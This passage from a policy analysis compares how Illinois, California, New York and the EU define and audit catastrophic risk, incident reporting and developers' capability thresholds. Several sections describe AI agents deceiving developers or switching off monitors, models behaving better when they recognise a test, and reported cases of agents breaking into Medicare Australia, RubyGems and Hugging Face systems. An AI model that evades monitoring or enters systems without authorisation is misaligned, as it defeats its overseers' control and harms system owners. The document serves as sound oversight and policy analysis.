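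| No "meaningful human oversight" | In clear cases | Logs show whether a person approved each step, but not whether that person understood it |

Suppose a developer estimates a 1 in 5,000 chance each year that its model will help someone release a pathogen that kills 10,000 people. One auditor could call the risk material because of the death toll, and another could call it immaterial because the chance is so small. Courts have long applied the word "foreseeable", but usually after an injury, when they know the victim and the cause. A developer has to apply it in advance to events that have never happened.

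The exclusion for public information is also hard to apply. A model might collect twenty facts from twenty published papers and turn them into a working set of instructions. Each fact is public, but the instructions may not be available anywhere "in a substantially similar form". Biologists could reasonably disagree about how much the model added.

The definition also excludes some serious misuse. If a criminal directs a model step by step through a cyberattack on a power grid that does $2 billion in damage, the attack falls outside the definition. A person supervised the model throughout, and the model did not help make a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon or evade anyone's control. If the criminal instead gives the model a target and leaves it to work unsupervised, the same attack is probably covered. A developer could therefore leave closely supervised cyberattacks out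 of its framework, and an auditor would have no statutory reason to object.

Illinois took this definition almost word for word from California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025. New York's legislature first passed its RAISE Act with the term "critical harm" instead, which started at 100 people killed or seriously injured, but later amendments brought its wording close to California's. Capitol News Illinois reported that the Illinois bill was modeled on the other two states' laws. A court ruling on "materially contribute" in one state could therefore guide auditors in all three.

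### Critical safety incidents

The Act also requires developers to tell the state about critical safety incidents, a duty that starts when it takes effect on January 1, 2027. There are four kinds:

- Someone gains unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), changes them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm.
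- Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
- A frontier model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk". This does not count if it happens in an evaluation designed to elicit such behavior.

Most items on this list apply only after someone has been hurt. If thieves copied the weights of a model that could help make a biological weapon, the developer would not have to report the theft unless death or injury followed. Leaving out such a theft is odd, because an auditor could confirm it from access logs.

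The clause on deception is the only one that clearly covers a near miss, but it is the hardest to apply. An agent might switch off a log because the log was slowing its work, or because the log would have recorded something its developer had forbidden. The log is off in both cases, and the agent's explanation may be unreliable. An auditor who concluded that the agent had deceived its developer would still have to judge whether the deception demonstrated an increase in catastrophic risk, a term that already requires many judgments to apply.

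Developers must report an incident within 72 hours of learning enough to reasonably believe that it has occurred. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. New York also allows 72 hours. California allows 15 days, or 24 hours for imminent danger, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), which comments on a proposed federal framework, warns that the phrase "critical safety incident" could cause years of argument. Congress passed a law on reporting cyberattacks against critical infrastructure in 2022, and four years later the definition of a reportable incident was still unsettled. Illinois's statute defines the term, but companies will still have to decide what "loss of control" means.

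### Would OpenAI have had to report the Medicare breach?

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government did not hear about it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

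The Illinois Act was not yet in force, but the table applies its definition as if it had been. This assumes that the agent ran on a model above the computing threshold.

| Kind of incident | Applied to the breach | Reportable? |
|---|---|---|
| Tampering with or theft of model weights, causing death or injury | The agent entered a government data portal, and there is no report that anyone took or changed model weights | No |
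| Harm from a catastrophic risk that materializes | The breach may have been an unsupervised cyberattack, but minor effects are far below 50 casualties or $1 billion | No |
| Loss of control causing death or injury | OpenAI arguably lost control of the agent, but there is no report of death or injury | No |
| Deception of the developer that shows greater catastrophic risk | Breaking into another organization's system is not enough, because the agent must have deceived OpenAI | Not on the public facts |

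OpenAI would therefore probably not have had to report the breach. The breach could be reportable if OpenAI's logs showed, for example, that the agent had disguised its activity to avoid OpenAI's monitoring. Even then, OpenAI would have been the first to decide whether the deception demonstrated a materially increased catastrophic risk. California's SB 53 was already in force in June and covers the same four kinds of incident, so OpenAI probably would not have had to report the breach there either.

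The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in 2025 might have covered the breach. The bill counted a frontier model acting on its own, other than at a user's request, as a safety incident if this gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, even when nobody had been injured.

Even a reportable breach might not have become known in Australia. Illinois officials may pass reports to the state legislature, the governor, the federal government and state agencies, but the Act does not mention foreign governments. The reports are exempt from public records requests, and the state's yearly summary will contain only anonymized totals.

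Auditors could more consistently apply a rule requiring developers to report every case in which an agent entered a computer system without the owner's authorization. Logs and the owner's records would usually show whether this had happened. The state would receive many trivial reports, but it could sort them by severity. California may move in this direction. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) refers to dozens of recent incidents in which models escaped test environments and exploited weaknesses in outside platforms, and recommends wider incident reporting.

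### What the auditor must report

Section 10(d) of the Illinois Act requires the auditor's report to describe whether the developer has "substantially complied" with Section 10, which contains the rules on frameworks and public disclosures. If there were material deviations, the report must describe and explain them and include any recommendations for improvement. It must also assess the developer's internal controls in detail, including whether the developer has put senior staff in charge of compliance and given them enough authority.

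The rest of the report helps readers judge the audit. The auditor lists the people who worked on the audit and any conflicts of interest, explains its method, and describes the information reviewed. The lead auditor signs to certify the results.

The Act does not define "substantially" or "material". Suppose a developer's framework requires outside testing for biological weapons risks before every release, and the developer has five of the six models it releases in a year tested. An auditor might reasonably find substantial compliance if the untested model was a small update, but if it was the most capable model of the year, most readers would want to know about the missing test before anything else. The Act also does not specify whether the audit must provide reasonable or limited assurance, so two reports with similar conclusions could rest on very different amounts of work.

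The developer must give the auditor everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of its public documents. But the developer may require the auditor to read material on its premises, and may restrict note-taking, copying and the removal of documents. These restrictions make sense for details of weapons tests, but they could also leave the auditor with incomplete working papers, which would make a critical finding harder to defend later.

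Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make payment depend on the audit's result. The auditor must have experience employing or contracting with people who understand the safety of frontier models. Unlike the EU's rules for platform audits, the Act does not limit how many years a firm can audit the same developer. It also does not expressly bar the auditor from selling consulting services to the developer, though a large consulting contract might count as a financial interest.

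The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. The developer makes the redactions itself and may remove material to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as those concerns permit.

The state also receives the redacted copy. If officials ask for access to the report, the Act again refers to a version "with redactions". But another clause exempts unredacted reports held by the state from public records requests. Lawmakers seem to have expected officials to have unredacted reports, but did not clearly require developers to provide them.

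### What the audit covers

The audit covers compliance with "this Section", meaning Section 10, so it does not directly cover incident reporting, which is in Section 15. A developer could fail to report a critical safety incident, face a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation, and still receive a favorable audit report.

Two other provisions narrow this gap. Under Section 10, the framework must describe how the developer identifies and responds to critical safety incidents, and the developer must follow it. If the framework commits the developer to reporting incidents to the state within 72 hours, the auditor can cite a missed report as a departure from the framework. Section 17 lets developers comply instead with an equivalent federal law, which must require audits of "critical safety incident reporting" at least equivalent to those under the Illinois Act. This wording suggests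 that the drafters thought the Illinois audit covered incident reporting, although the audit clause doesn't mention it.

The audit also covers what developers say about catastrophic risk. Section 10 prohibits materially false or misleading statements about it, unless the developer made them in good faith and they were reasonable. For example, a developer might announce that its new model gives beginners no meaningful help with biological weapons when its own tests showed the opposite. An auditor with access to the test results could report the contradiction without estimating the chance of an attack.

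Each developer sets its own capability thresholds. Its framework must describe how it approaches "defining and assessing thresholds" for models that could pose a catastrophic risk, but the Act does not specify any threshold or the safeguards that must follow once a model crosses one. One developer could tighten its safeguards when a model can help a biology graduate plan a weapon, another could wait until the model can guide a complete beginner, and both could comply fully. A California Assembly analysis describes the same approach in SB 53, noting that the bill sets no particular standards for developers' disclosures.

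The Act also requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices" without naming any. In American accounting, this phrase normally refers to standards for auditing financial statements, which offer little guidance on testing a model. The AICPA's attestation standards or the IAASB's ISAE 3000 would fit better, but an accountant who follows them may have to turn down a framework that is too vague to serve as criteria. A technical consultancy that doesn't follow them could accept the same framework, so a developer with a vague framework could shop for an auditor willing to accept it.

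### How detailed a framework should be

*Show Your Work*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, argues that several developers' existing frameworks are too vague to audit. It quotes the commitment "we may also solicit external expert input", which a developer keeps whether or not it consults anyone.

An auditable version might read: "Before releasing any model above our biological threshold, we will give two outside biosecurity specialists at least ten working days of access, and record our response to each recommendation." An auditor could check the specialists' contracts, the access dates and the written responses. Two auditors would almost certainly reach the same finding, but neither could tell from these records alone whether ten days was long enough.

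The penalties discourage this kind of detail. A developer that fails to follow its own framework can owe up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one, and it could violate the specific promise in several ways but the vague one in almost none. Publicity may encourage detail, because customers and journalists can compare frameworks. A developer that materially changes its framework must also publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, so it cannot quietly replace "will" with "may".

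*Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report by Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026), treats the level of detail as one of the choices California must make early in implementing SB 53. They expect these choices to shape how the state manages AI risk for years. They describe SB 53 as a way of gathering evidence in which companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, and public bodies check their claims. They warn that overly rigid rules could lock in practices that turn out not to work, but that waiting too long could leave the public exposed to serious risks.

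If the purpose is to gather evidence, a vague framework fails even before an audit, because nobody can learn whether a practice works from a document that doesn't describe it. A framework needs to specify what the developer will measure and when, what result triggers action, and who decides. It can leave out test questions and filter designs, which could help attackers and would go out of date with each new model. The developer could give these to the auditor privately.

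### Where the standards and auditors will come from

California is trying to fill part of the gap in the Illinois Act. On September 9, 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813, which creates a framework for independent organizations that assess AI systems, and AB 1405, which creates a state registry of AI auditors. StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) reports that Newsom said recent incidents had reinforced the need for "meaningful safeguards". According to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026), both laws define a "covered AI audit" as an assessment of the internal controls, processes or systems needed to comply with state law.

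SB 813 sets criteria for designating "independent verification organizations". The Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* explains that the California Government Operations Agency will convene working groups to develop standards and procedures for these organizations. Under an earlier version of the bill, described in a July 2026 California Assembly analysis, a commission would have written two sets of standards, one for minimum compliance with the law and another for systems that substantially exceed it. An auditor using the higher standard could have distinguished a strong safety program from one that barely complied.

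AB 1405 requires the agency to open the registry by January 1, 2029. From that date, nobody may sell or conduct a covered AI audit in California without registering. Auditors must give each client a signed and dated statement that they followed the law's requirements, and the public can report misconduct. Licensed accountants who meet certain conditions are exempt from some disclosure and independence rules, since they already answer to the state accountancy board.

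Lawmakers made the independence rules less precise before passing the bill. The legislative history in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) shows that earlier versions barred auditors from taking a job with a client within 12 months of completing an audit, and from auditing a company that had employed them in the previous 12 months. The final law bars them from seeking or accepting a job with the client while working on the audit. It also bars any relationship that would "reasonably be expected to impair" their independence. People can disagree about which relationships meet that standard, so it is harder to check than a 12-month gap between two dates.

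Illinois will require audits a year before California's registry must open, so the first Illinois auditors may have to develop their own methods. Newsom has since ordered agencies to speed up work on both California laws.

Virginia is at an earlier stage. Its HB 797 directs a legislative commission on technology and science to study licensing independent AI auditors and recommend legislation. The Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group that supports such audits and advised lawmakers on them, expects Virginia legislators to consider a licensing bill in early 2027.

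### Disclosure or state standards

Supporters of the Illinois law present it as a modest precaution. Its sponsor, state senator Mary Edly-Allen, said it puts safeguards in place "before a preventable catastrophe occurs", according to the Illinois Senate Democrats. Pritzker argued that states had to act because Congress and the president would not.

Some researchers who are wary of heavy regulation also favor the disclosure approach that the three states share. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. The Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* argues that SB 53 leaves developers room to experiment because it relies on disclosure and incident reports instead of technical requirements. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes the states as test beds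 whose experience should inform a national law.

The law firm Akerman compares SB 315 to federal securities law, which requires companies to disclose risks and leaves investors to decide what to do about them. The comparison is only partly reassuring, because a person who lives near the site of a chemical attack cannot opt out of the developer's decisions the way an investor can by selling shares.

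Critics of SB 53 have focused on its lack of an outside check. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that California would have to rely on media reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions to find out whether developers keep their commitments. Illinois's audit requirement addresses much of this objection. The NYU center credits the Illinois law with "real, if modest, accountability", but wants other states to set substantive standards for an adequate framework. It also suggests that Illinois officials publish non-binding guidance on what counts as an adequate audit.

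The Business Software Alliance, an industry group, opposed SB 813 and AB 1405. It argued that California was creating its own auditing rules while national and international standards were still developing, which could add to fragmentation. OpenAI supported both bills and also asked Congress for national requirements. The fragmentation argument is stronger against separate state standards than against the Illinois audit itself, because a developer can use one framework in all three states as long as the states' definitions remain similar.

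California's November 2026 recommendations would depart from the disclosure approach. Under them, the state would set baseline standards for all AI companies, and developers would undergo independent testing and verification throughout training, development and deployment. There is still a good case for letting developers experiment with capability thresholds, because nobody has shown exactly how much help with a weapon is too much. There is less reason to delay incident reporting requirements. Lawmakers could require developers to report stolen model weights and break-ins now, and auditors could check those reports against logs without first agreeing on what makes a risk catastrophic.

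## Systemic risk and serious incidents under the EU AI Act

The Illinois law requires developers to hire an auditor but lets them decide how to assess a risk. The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, does not require an outside audit of the companies that develop the most capable models, but a detailed code of practice describes how they can identify, measure and document the risks. An auditor could use parts of that code as criteria.

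### Two definitions

The Act, as reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, defines risk as the combination of a harm's probability and severity. A systemic risk is specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose AI models, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. It must significantly affect the EU market, either through the model's reach or through actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale to the companies and people who use the model or build on it.

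Systemic risk covers both misuse and model failure. *Recital 110*, part of the Act's preamble reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, lists misuse and a model's reliability among the conditions that influence systemic risk.

The definition gives no probability or amount of harm, whereas the US state laws do specify an amount: more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. The models it covers also change as the technology advances. A model that can help with cyberattacks could fall outside the definition in two years because newer models are more capable, even though it would be just as useful to an attacker.

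The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if training it took more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the Illinois threshold.

The definition of a serious incident is easier to apply because it concerns harm that has already happened. An incident or malfunction of an AI system is serious if it directly or indirectly leads to one of the following:

- a death, or serious harm to a person's health
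- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

Auditors could disagree about whether an AI system "indirectly" led to a death. If a man kills himself after months of conversations with a chatbot, two auditors could agree on what the messages said but disagree about whether the chatbot led to his death. The thresholds are also uneven. A two-day power cut might not count as a disruption because engineers can reverse it, while a small breach of privacy law might count because the rights clause does not require the breach to be serious.

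### The Code of Practice

The Act's duties for these developers are broad, so the Commission appointed independent experts to write a more specific guide, the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, published in July 2025. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) led the work on its Safety and Security chapter. Developers can sign the Code to help show that they comply with the Act, but following it is not conclusive proof. Developers that do not sign have to show compliance another way.

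The first signatories of the Code of Practice, in August 2025, included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, and Meta refused to sign. Developers have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2, 2025 into compliance with the Act, according to Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

Each signatory writes a framework describing how it will manage systemic risks and gives an unredacted copy to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules. It then takes the following steps for each major release.

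Every signatory starts by identifying the risks. It must consider four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. It must also look for others. Loss of control means people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Cyber offence means enabling large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks, for example by making them much easier for beginners.

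The developer writes scenarios of how each risk could lead to harm, tests the model, and estimates the probability and severity of the harm. The estimate can be a range of percentages or a single word such as "moderate".

The developer must also divide each of the four risks into measurable tiers based on what a model can do, with at least one tier above the model's current level. The developer explains which tiers it considers acceptable and why, adds a safety margin, and may proceed only if it finds the risks acceptable. Otherwise, it must add safeguards or hold the model back, then reassess the risks.

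The table applies these steps to one misuse risk and one failure risk. The developer and all the details are invented.

| Step | Cyber offence | Loss of control | What an outside assessor could verify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenario | Criminals use the model to break into hospitals and demand ransoms | An agent copies itself to a server its operators cannot see | That the scenarios exist, but not that they are the most important ones |
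| Test | The model attacks 10 practice networks with tools that criminals would use | The model does 300 tasks that would be easier if it switched off its monitor | The tools, transcripts and scores, and whether a repeat test gives similar results |
| Estimate | "Unlikely, high impact" | "Moderate" | That the developer followed its own method |
| Next tier | Breaks into at least 6 of 10 networks | Succeeds in at least half of its attempts when told to switch off the monitor | That the tier is measurable and that the developer set it before the test |
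| Safeguard | A filter blocks requests for attack help | Staff can shut down the agent from a separate system | Whether the filter and the shutdown work under attack |
| Decision | The model breaks into 5 networks, so the developer releases it | The model succeeds in 20% of attempts when told to, so the developer releases it | That the results came before the decision, and who approved it |

The cyber test is the easier of the two to audit. The Code requires testing at least as thorough as the relevant attackers could manage, so an assessor could object if the developer had tested the model without hacking tools that criminals can download for free. But the Code calls only for an "appropriate" safety margin. The model in the table is one network short of the next tier, and assessors could reasonably disagree about whether that margin is enough.

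Loss-of-control risk depends on both what a model can do and what it tends to do (its propensities). An agent that can switch off its monitor is much less worrying if it never does so without instructions. Under the Code, developers must base tiers on capabilities but can choose whether to include propensities. The developer in the table could therefore comply with a tier that covers only what happens when someone tells the model to switch off the monitor.

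Propensities are also hard to test. If the model never switched off its monitor in 300 ordinary tasks, the true rate of doing so could be as high as about 1%, at 95% confidence. The model might recognize the test and behave better than usual. Under the Code, developers should minimize this risk. An assessor can check what they tried but can't easily check whether it worked.

The Code's most precise benchmark is for security. Developers must protect unreleased models against several kinds of attacker, including outside groups roughly equivalent to ten experienced cybersecurity professionals spending several months and up to €1 million on one operation. An auditor could test this protection by hiring a similar team to try to steal the model's weights. The Code does not define an acceptable level of risk from cyber offence or loss of control in comparable detail.

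### The Model Report and outside evaluators

The developer must normally give the AI Office a Model Report by the time it releases a model. The report contains a detailed justification for considering the risks acceptable, the conditions under which that justification would no longer hold, and the relevant test results. The developer generally has to update the report at least every six months for its most capable models. It has to publish only a summary, and only where this is necessary to assess or reduce the risks.

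The report must also include at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test, and the AI Office can ask for more. If the developer had scored 10% of a test's results wrongly, there would be a 59% chance that five samples included none of those errors.

Developers must also have qualified independent evaluators test the model, with two exceptions. One is for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one. The new model must not score more than negligibly higher on relevant benchmarks or raise any materially different risk scenario, and the developer must know of no other reason to think it riskier. The earlier model can be one that was released before the Code and never went through its process. This exception is unlikely to help a developer's new flagship, which will usually score higher than its predecessors.

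The other exception applies if the developer searches early and still cannot find a qualified evaluator. The Code gives a public call lasting 20 business days as an example of such a search. An assessor could confirm that the call took place, but might find it harder to judge whether the pay and access offered would have attracted a qualified evaluator. The developer must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable, though the Code does not specify how large that allowance should be.

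The Code does not require outside evaluators who test a model to give an opinion on whether the developer chose sensible tiers or followed its framework. It calls for external assurance on risk management only "as appropriate", while the EU's large online platforms must have an outside audit every year.

Many experts favored going further. In the survey for *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024), between 62% and 87%, depending on the type of risk, agreed that independent audits of models before release would effectively reduce the risk, and 98% considered such audits technically feasible.

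### Reporting an incident

Signatories must report serious incidents to the AI Office, and the deadline depends on the harm.

| Harm | Deadline for the first report | On the Act's list? |
|---|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | Yes |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or a model copying its own weights | 5 days | No |
| Death | 10 days | Yes |
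| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights | 15 days | Yes |

The time to report starts when the developer learns that its model was involved, or that a link is reasonably likely. The developer must send updates at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. An auditor could check all of these dates if the developer recorded when it first learned of the problem.

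The second row covers cybersecurity breaches, which are not on the Act's list of serious incidents. Under the Code's glossary, the Act's definitions prevail over any competing reading. A developer could therefore argue that it has to report a breach only if the breach also caused one of the listed harms.

In May 2026, OpenAI's AI systems broke into RubyGems, a site that distributes software packages for the Ruby programming language. The site suspended new registrations for four days and removed more than 500 malicious files, according to The Brussels Times' *OpenAI confirms autonomous AI breaches* (2026). OpenAI said the systems had used the site only to reach the internet for harmless tasks.

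The incident appears to fit the Code's category of cyberattacks, but it is much less clear whether it qualifies as a serious incident under the Act. There are no reports of deaths, the site reopened registrations, and people could disagree about whether a clean-up of 500 files amounts to serious harm to property.

Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reported that a Commission spokesperson had confirmed that OpenAI did not file a formal incident report. It added that the law is not entirely clear about how serious an incident must be to require a report. Soares (2026) wrote in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* that the Act required OpenAI to file one.

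Other incidents raise similar doubts. In *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, Hennis (2026) questioned whether the Act required a report that OpenAI filed. In July, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, Herbosch (2026) argued that this incident was reportable but that future ones may not be.

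To make such events comparable across borders, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) in 2024 defined an AI incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads to harm. The harms resemble those in the EU's list, but they need not be serious, and disruptions need not be irreversible. The OECD defined an AI hazard as an event that could plausibly lead to an incident.

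Under the OECD's definitions, the RubyGems case would be recorded either way, as an incident if the disruption counts as harm and as a hazard if it does not. In 2025 the OECD added a common reporting framework with 29 criteria. If countries used it, researchers could compare a break-in in Belgium with one in Australia even if only one country's law required a report. But the framework is voluntary, and the word "plausibly" in the definition of a hazard is loose. One country could record every agent that strays outside its instructions as a hazard, while another could record only those that enter someone else's computer.

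### High-risk systems

The Act has separate rules for "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants or form part of a medical device. Before selling one, the provider must complete a conformity assessment to show that the system meets the Act's requirements, including those on data quality, accuracy and human oversight. Providers themselves assess most systems for sensitive uses such as hiring. A notified body, an officially authorized outside certifier, examines some biometric systems and many products that already needed outside certification.

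The requirements are general, such as that a system must have an "appropriate" level of accuracy. European standards bodies were supposed to turn such phrases into harmonised standards, technical standards written at the Commission's request. A system is presumed to comply with the Act if its provider follows them. The standards were not ready in time, so providers and certifiers had no shared criteria.

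The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed the main high-risk duties. They now apply from December 2, 2027 to systems for sensitive uses, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in regulated products. The delay gives the standards bodies more time to finish their work, but until then, two certifiers could hold the same hiring tool to different levels of accuracy.

### What the AI Office has done

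The AI Office gained powers to enforce the rules for general-purpose models on August 2, 2026. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reported that the office can evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported that the office's evaluation unit had 36 staff.

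On August 24, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to developers of general-purpose models, with additional questions for those whose models have systemic risk, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Soares reported that the requests focused on security, independent testing and monitoring after release.

After the break-ins, the Commission took a firmer tone. On September 11, a spokesperson said it could restrict, withdraw or recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). Euronews reported that OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily handed over documents, but the AI Office considered them insufficient and sent formal requests (summarized in Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that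 in November the Commission asked both companies how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed as a result.

The AI Office may not have full authority over the incidents that prompted these questions. Article 3 excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market, and some of the break-ins happened during tests. The Commission told Tech Policy Press that developers' duties begin with a model's large pre-training run. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares there is no clear consensus, because the Act regulates products and relies on concepts such as "placing on the market".

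The Code is clearer on this point because its signatories accept that they should manage risks throughout development. Harshvardhan Pandit of Trinity College Dublin suggested regulators examine whether companies are keeping those commitments. An auditor could help by checking, for example, whether OpenAI reassessed its models' risks after the Hugging Face break-in.

### Do developers mark their own work?

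Under the Code, a developer writes the scenarios, sets the tiers and decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. In November, Uuk described an open letter to EU leaders objecting that the most demanding duties rest on developers' own declarations. Its supporters, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, asked the EU to build the capacity to verify developers' claims, including their test results and how much computing power they use.

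CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, notes that developers must set their tiers in advance, which prevents them from relaxing their standards just before a release. This constraint is limited, because a developer can update its framework as long as it records how and why and sends the new version to the AI Office. An auditor could report that a developer had raised its cyber tier a month before a release, but would have no common standard for judging whether the reason was good enough.

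The usual argument for this flexibility is that fixed thresholds soon become obsolete, and the Act's own computing threshold supports it. The experts who led the drafting of the chapter expected the duties to apply to only 5 to 15 companies, but warned in a statement on Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page that hundreds of models could exceed the threshold within a few years. A fixed set of hacking tests would have a similar problem, since models would soon pass all of them.

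But a threshold that becomes outdated should be revised rather than left to each developer to set. The same experts proposed reviewing the chapter regularly, for example every two years, with emergency updates in rare cases. The AI Office could use those reviews to set minimum tiers, and it is well placed to do so because it receives every signatory's framework and Model Reports. If most developers required stronger safeguards once a model could break into six of ten practice networks unaided, the AI Office could make that the minimum and replace the networks when they become too easy.

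Cyber offence would be the best place to start, because developers can already measure it with repeatable tests. A common tier for loss of control would have to wait for better tests of what models do when they do not know they are being watched. The experts also recommended expanding the AI Office's safety unit to 100 staff. The unit had 36 in July, and it would need more to check developers' results against shared tiers.

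## AI developers' own risk thresholds and outside reviews of them

Until regulators set shared tiers, an auditor has to judge a developer against its own frontier AI framework, which several laws now require it to publish. Twelve developers had published one by December 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates the most capable AI models, has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports.

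Most of what an auditor can report depends on how a framework words its capability thresholds, the levels of ability at which a model would pose a severe risk and need stronger safeguards.

### What the thresholds say

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* tracks three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI rates each against "high" and "critical" thresholds, and *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* quotes the "high" thresholds from the April 2025 version. Anthropic's thresholds are in its Responsible Scaling Policy. The table shows the two-auditor test applied to one threshold for each type of risk.

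| Risk | Threshold | What two auditors could agree on | Where they could differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological misuse | OpenAI: the model gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables them to create known biological or chemical threats | Who is a novice (anyone with a basic relevant technical background) and the baseline for comparison (tools available in 2021) | How much help is "meaningful" |
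| Cyber misuse | OpenAI: the model removes bottlenecks to scaling up attacks, for example by "automating end-to-end cyber operations against reasonably hardened targets" | Whether the model completed an attack on a named network without human help | Whether the network was "reasonably hardened" |
| Loss of control | Anthropic: AI could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year" | The years that set the normal pace | How to measure progress, and how much of any speed-up came from AI |

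OpenAI's biological threshold is the most specific of the three, but two auditors could still disagree about whether a trial result meets it. In a hypothetical trial, 40 biology graduates try to make a harmless stand-in for a pathogen with 2021 tools, and 40 others try with the model's help. Four succeed in the first group and nine in the second. One auditor could call the help meaningful because the success rate more than doubled. The other could say that a difference this small may be due to chance, or that the stand-in is easier to make than a real pathogen. OpenAI could prevent most of this disagreement by specifying the task, the number of participants and the increase in success that counts as meaningful.

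Anthropic's threshold measures loss of control only indirectly, through a model's ability to speed up AI research. The concern is that such models could advance faster than people can keep them under control. OpenAI's self-improvement threshold has a similar purpose. A model crosses it if its impact equals that of giving every OpenAI researcher in 2024 a "highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant". Outsiders would struggle to apply this test because they do not know how much such an assistant would have helped.

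Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) also starts from capability levels, which the company calls Critical Capability Levels. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis, found that the latest version improves on earlier ones but still relies on internal judgment, with limited external accountability.

A company can still use a vague threshold as an internal warning if it applies the threshold cautiously. In 2026 OpenAI, which had rated its earlier models no higher than "high", announced that it could not rule out that a model had "critical" cyber capabilities. An auditor could confirm when OpenAI reached this conclusion and which safeguards it then added. An auditor would find it harder to judge whether OpenAI should have reached the conclusion one model earlier, because that depends on how much doubt the company will tolerate when ruling out a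 capability.

### How the wording has changed since 2023

The first version of Anthropic's policy, in September 2023, included a commitment to pause development if the company could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. It also required Anthropic to test its models every three months and to leave a sixfold buffer in those tests for growth in the models' scale. One benchmark for autonomy consisted of tasks that take an expert two to eight hours.

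These numbers made lapses easy to find. In October 2024 Anthropic reported that it had finished one round of tests three days late, had left out some basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, and had not designed the tests in one domain to establish the sixfold buffer. It responded by extending the testing interval to six months and concluded that its policy needed more flexibility, according to its log of policy changes (Anthropic, 2026). Its argument about the buffer was reasonable, since it said existing techniques could not predict capabilities that confidently. But an auditor can confirm a missed deadline by comparing two dates, and no later threshold in the policy is as easy to check.

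Some later changes made the wording more precise. In March 2025 Anthropic split its threshold for AI research in two, one for fully automating entry-level research and one for dramatically accelerating progress. After it rewrote the policy in February 2026, readers pointed out that the phrase about compressing two years of progress into one could mean either that AI capabilities improve twice as fast or that researchers become twice as productive. Two careful auditors could therefore have reached opposite findings. Anthropic clarified in April that it meant the first.

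In the same period, Anthropic acknowledged that ruling out that a model had reached its threshold for automated AI research required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It revised its threshold for new chemical and biological weapons in May. Anthropic (2026) lists version 3.4, from July 2026, as the company's current policy.

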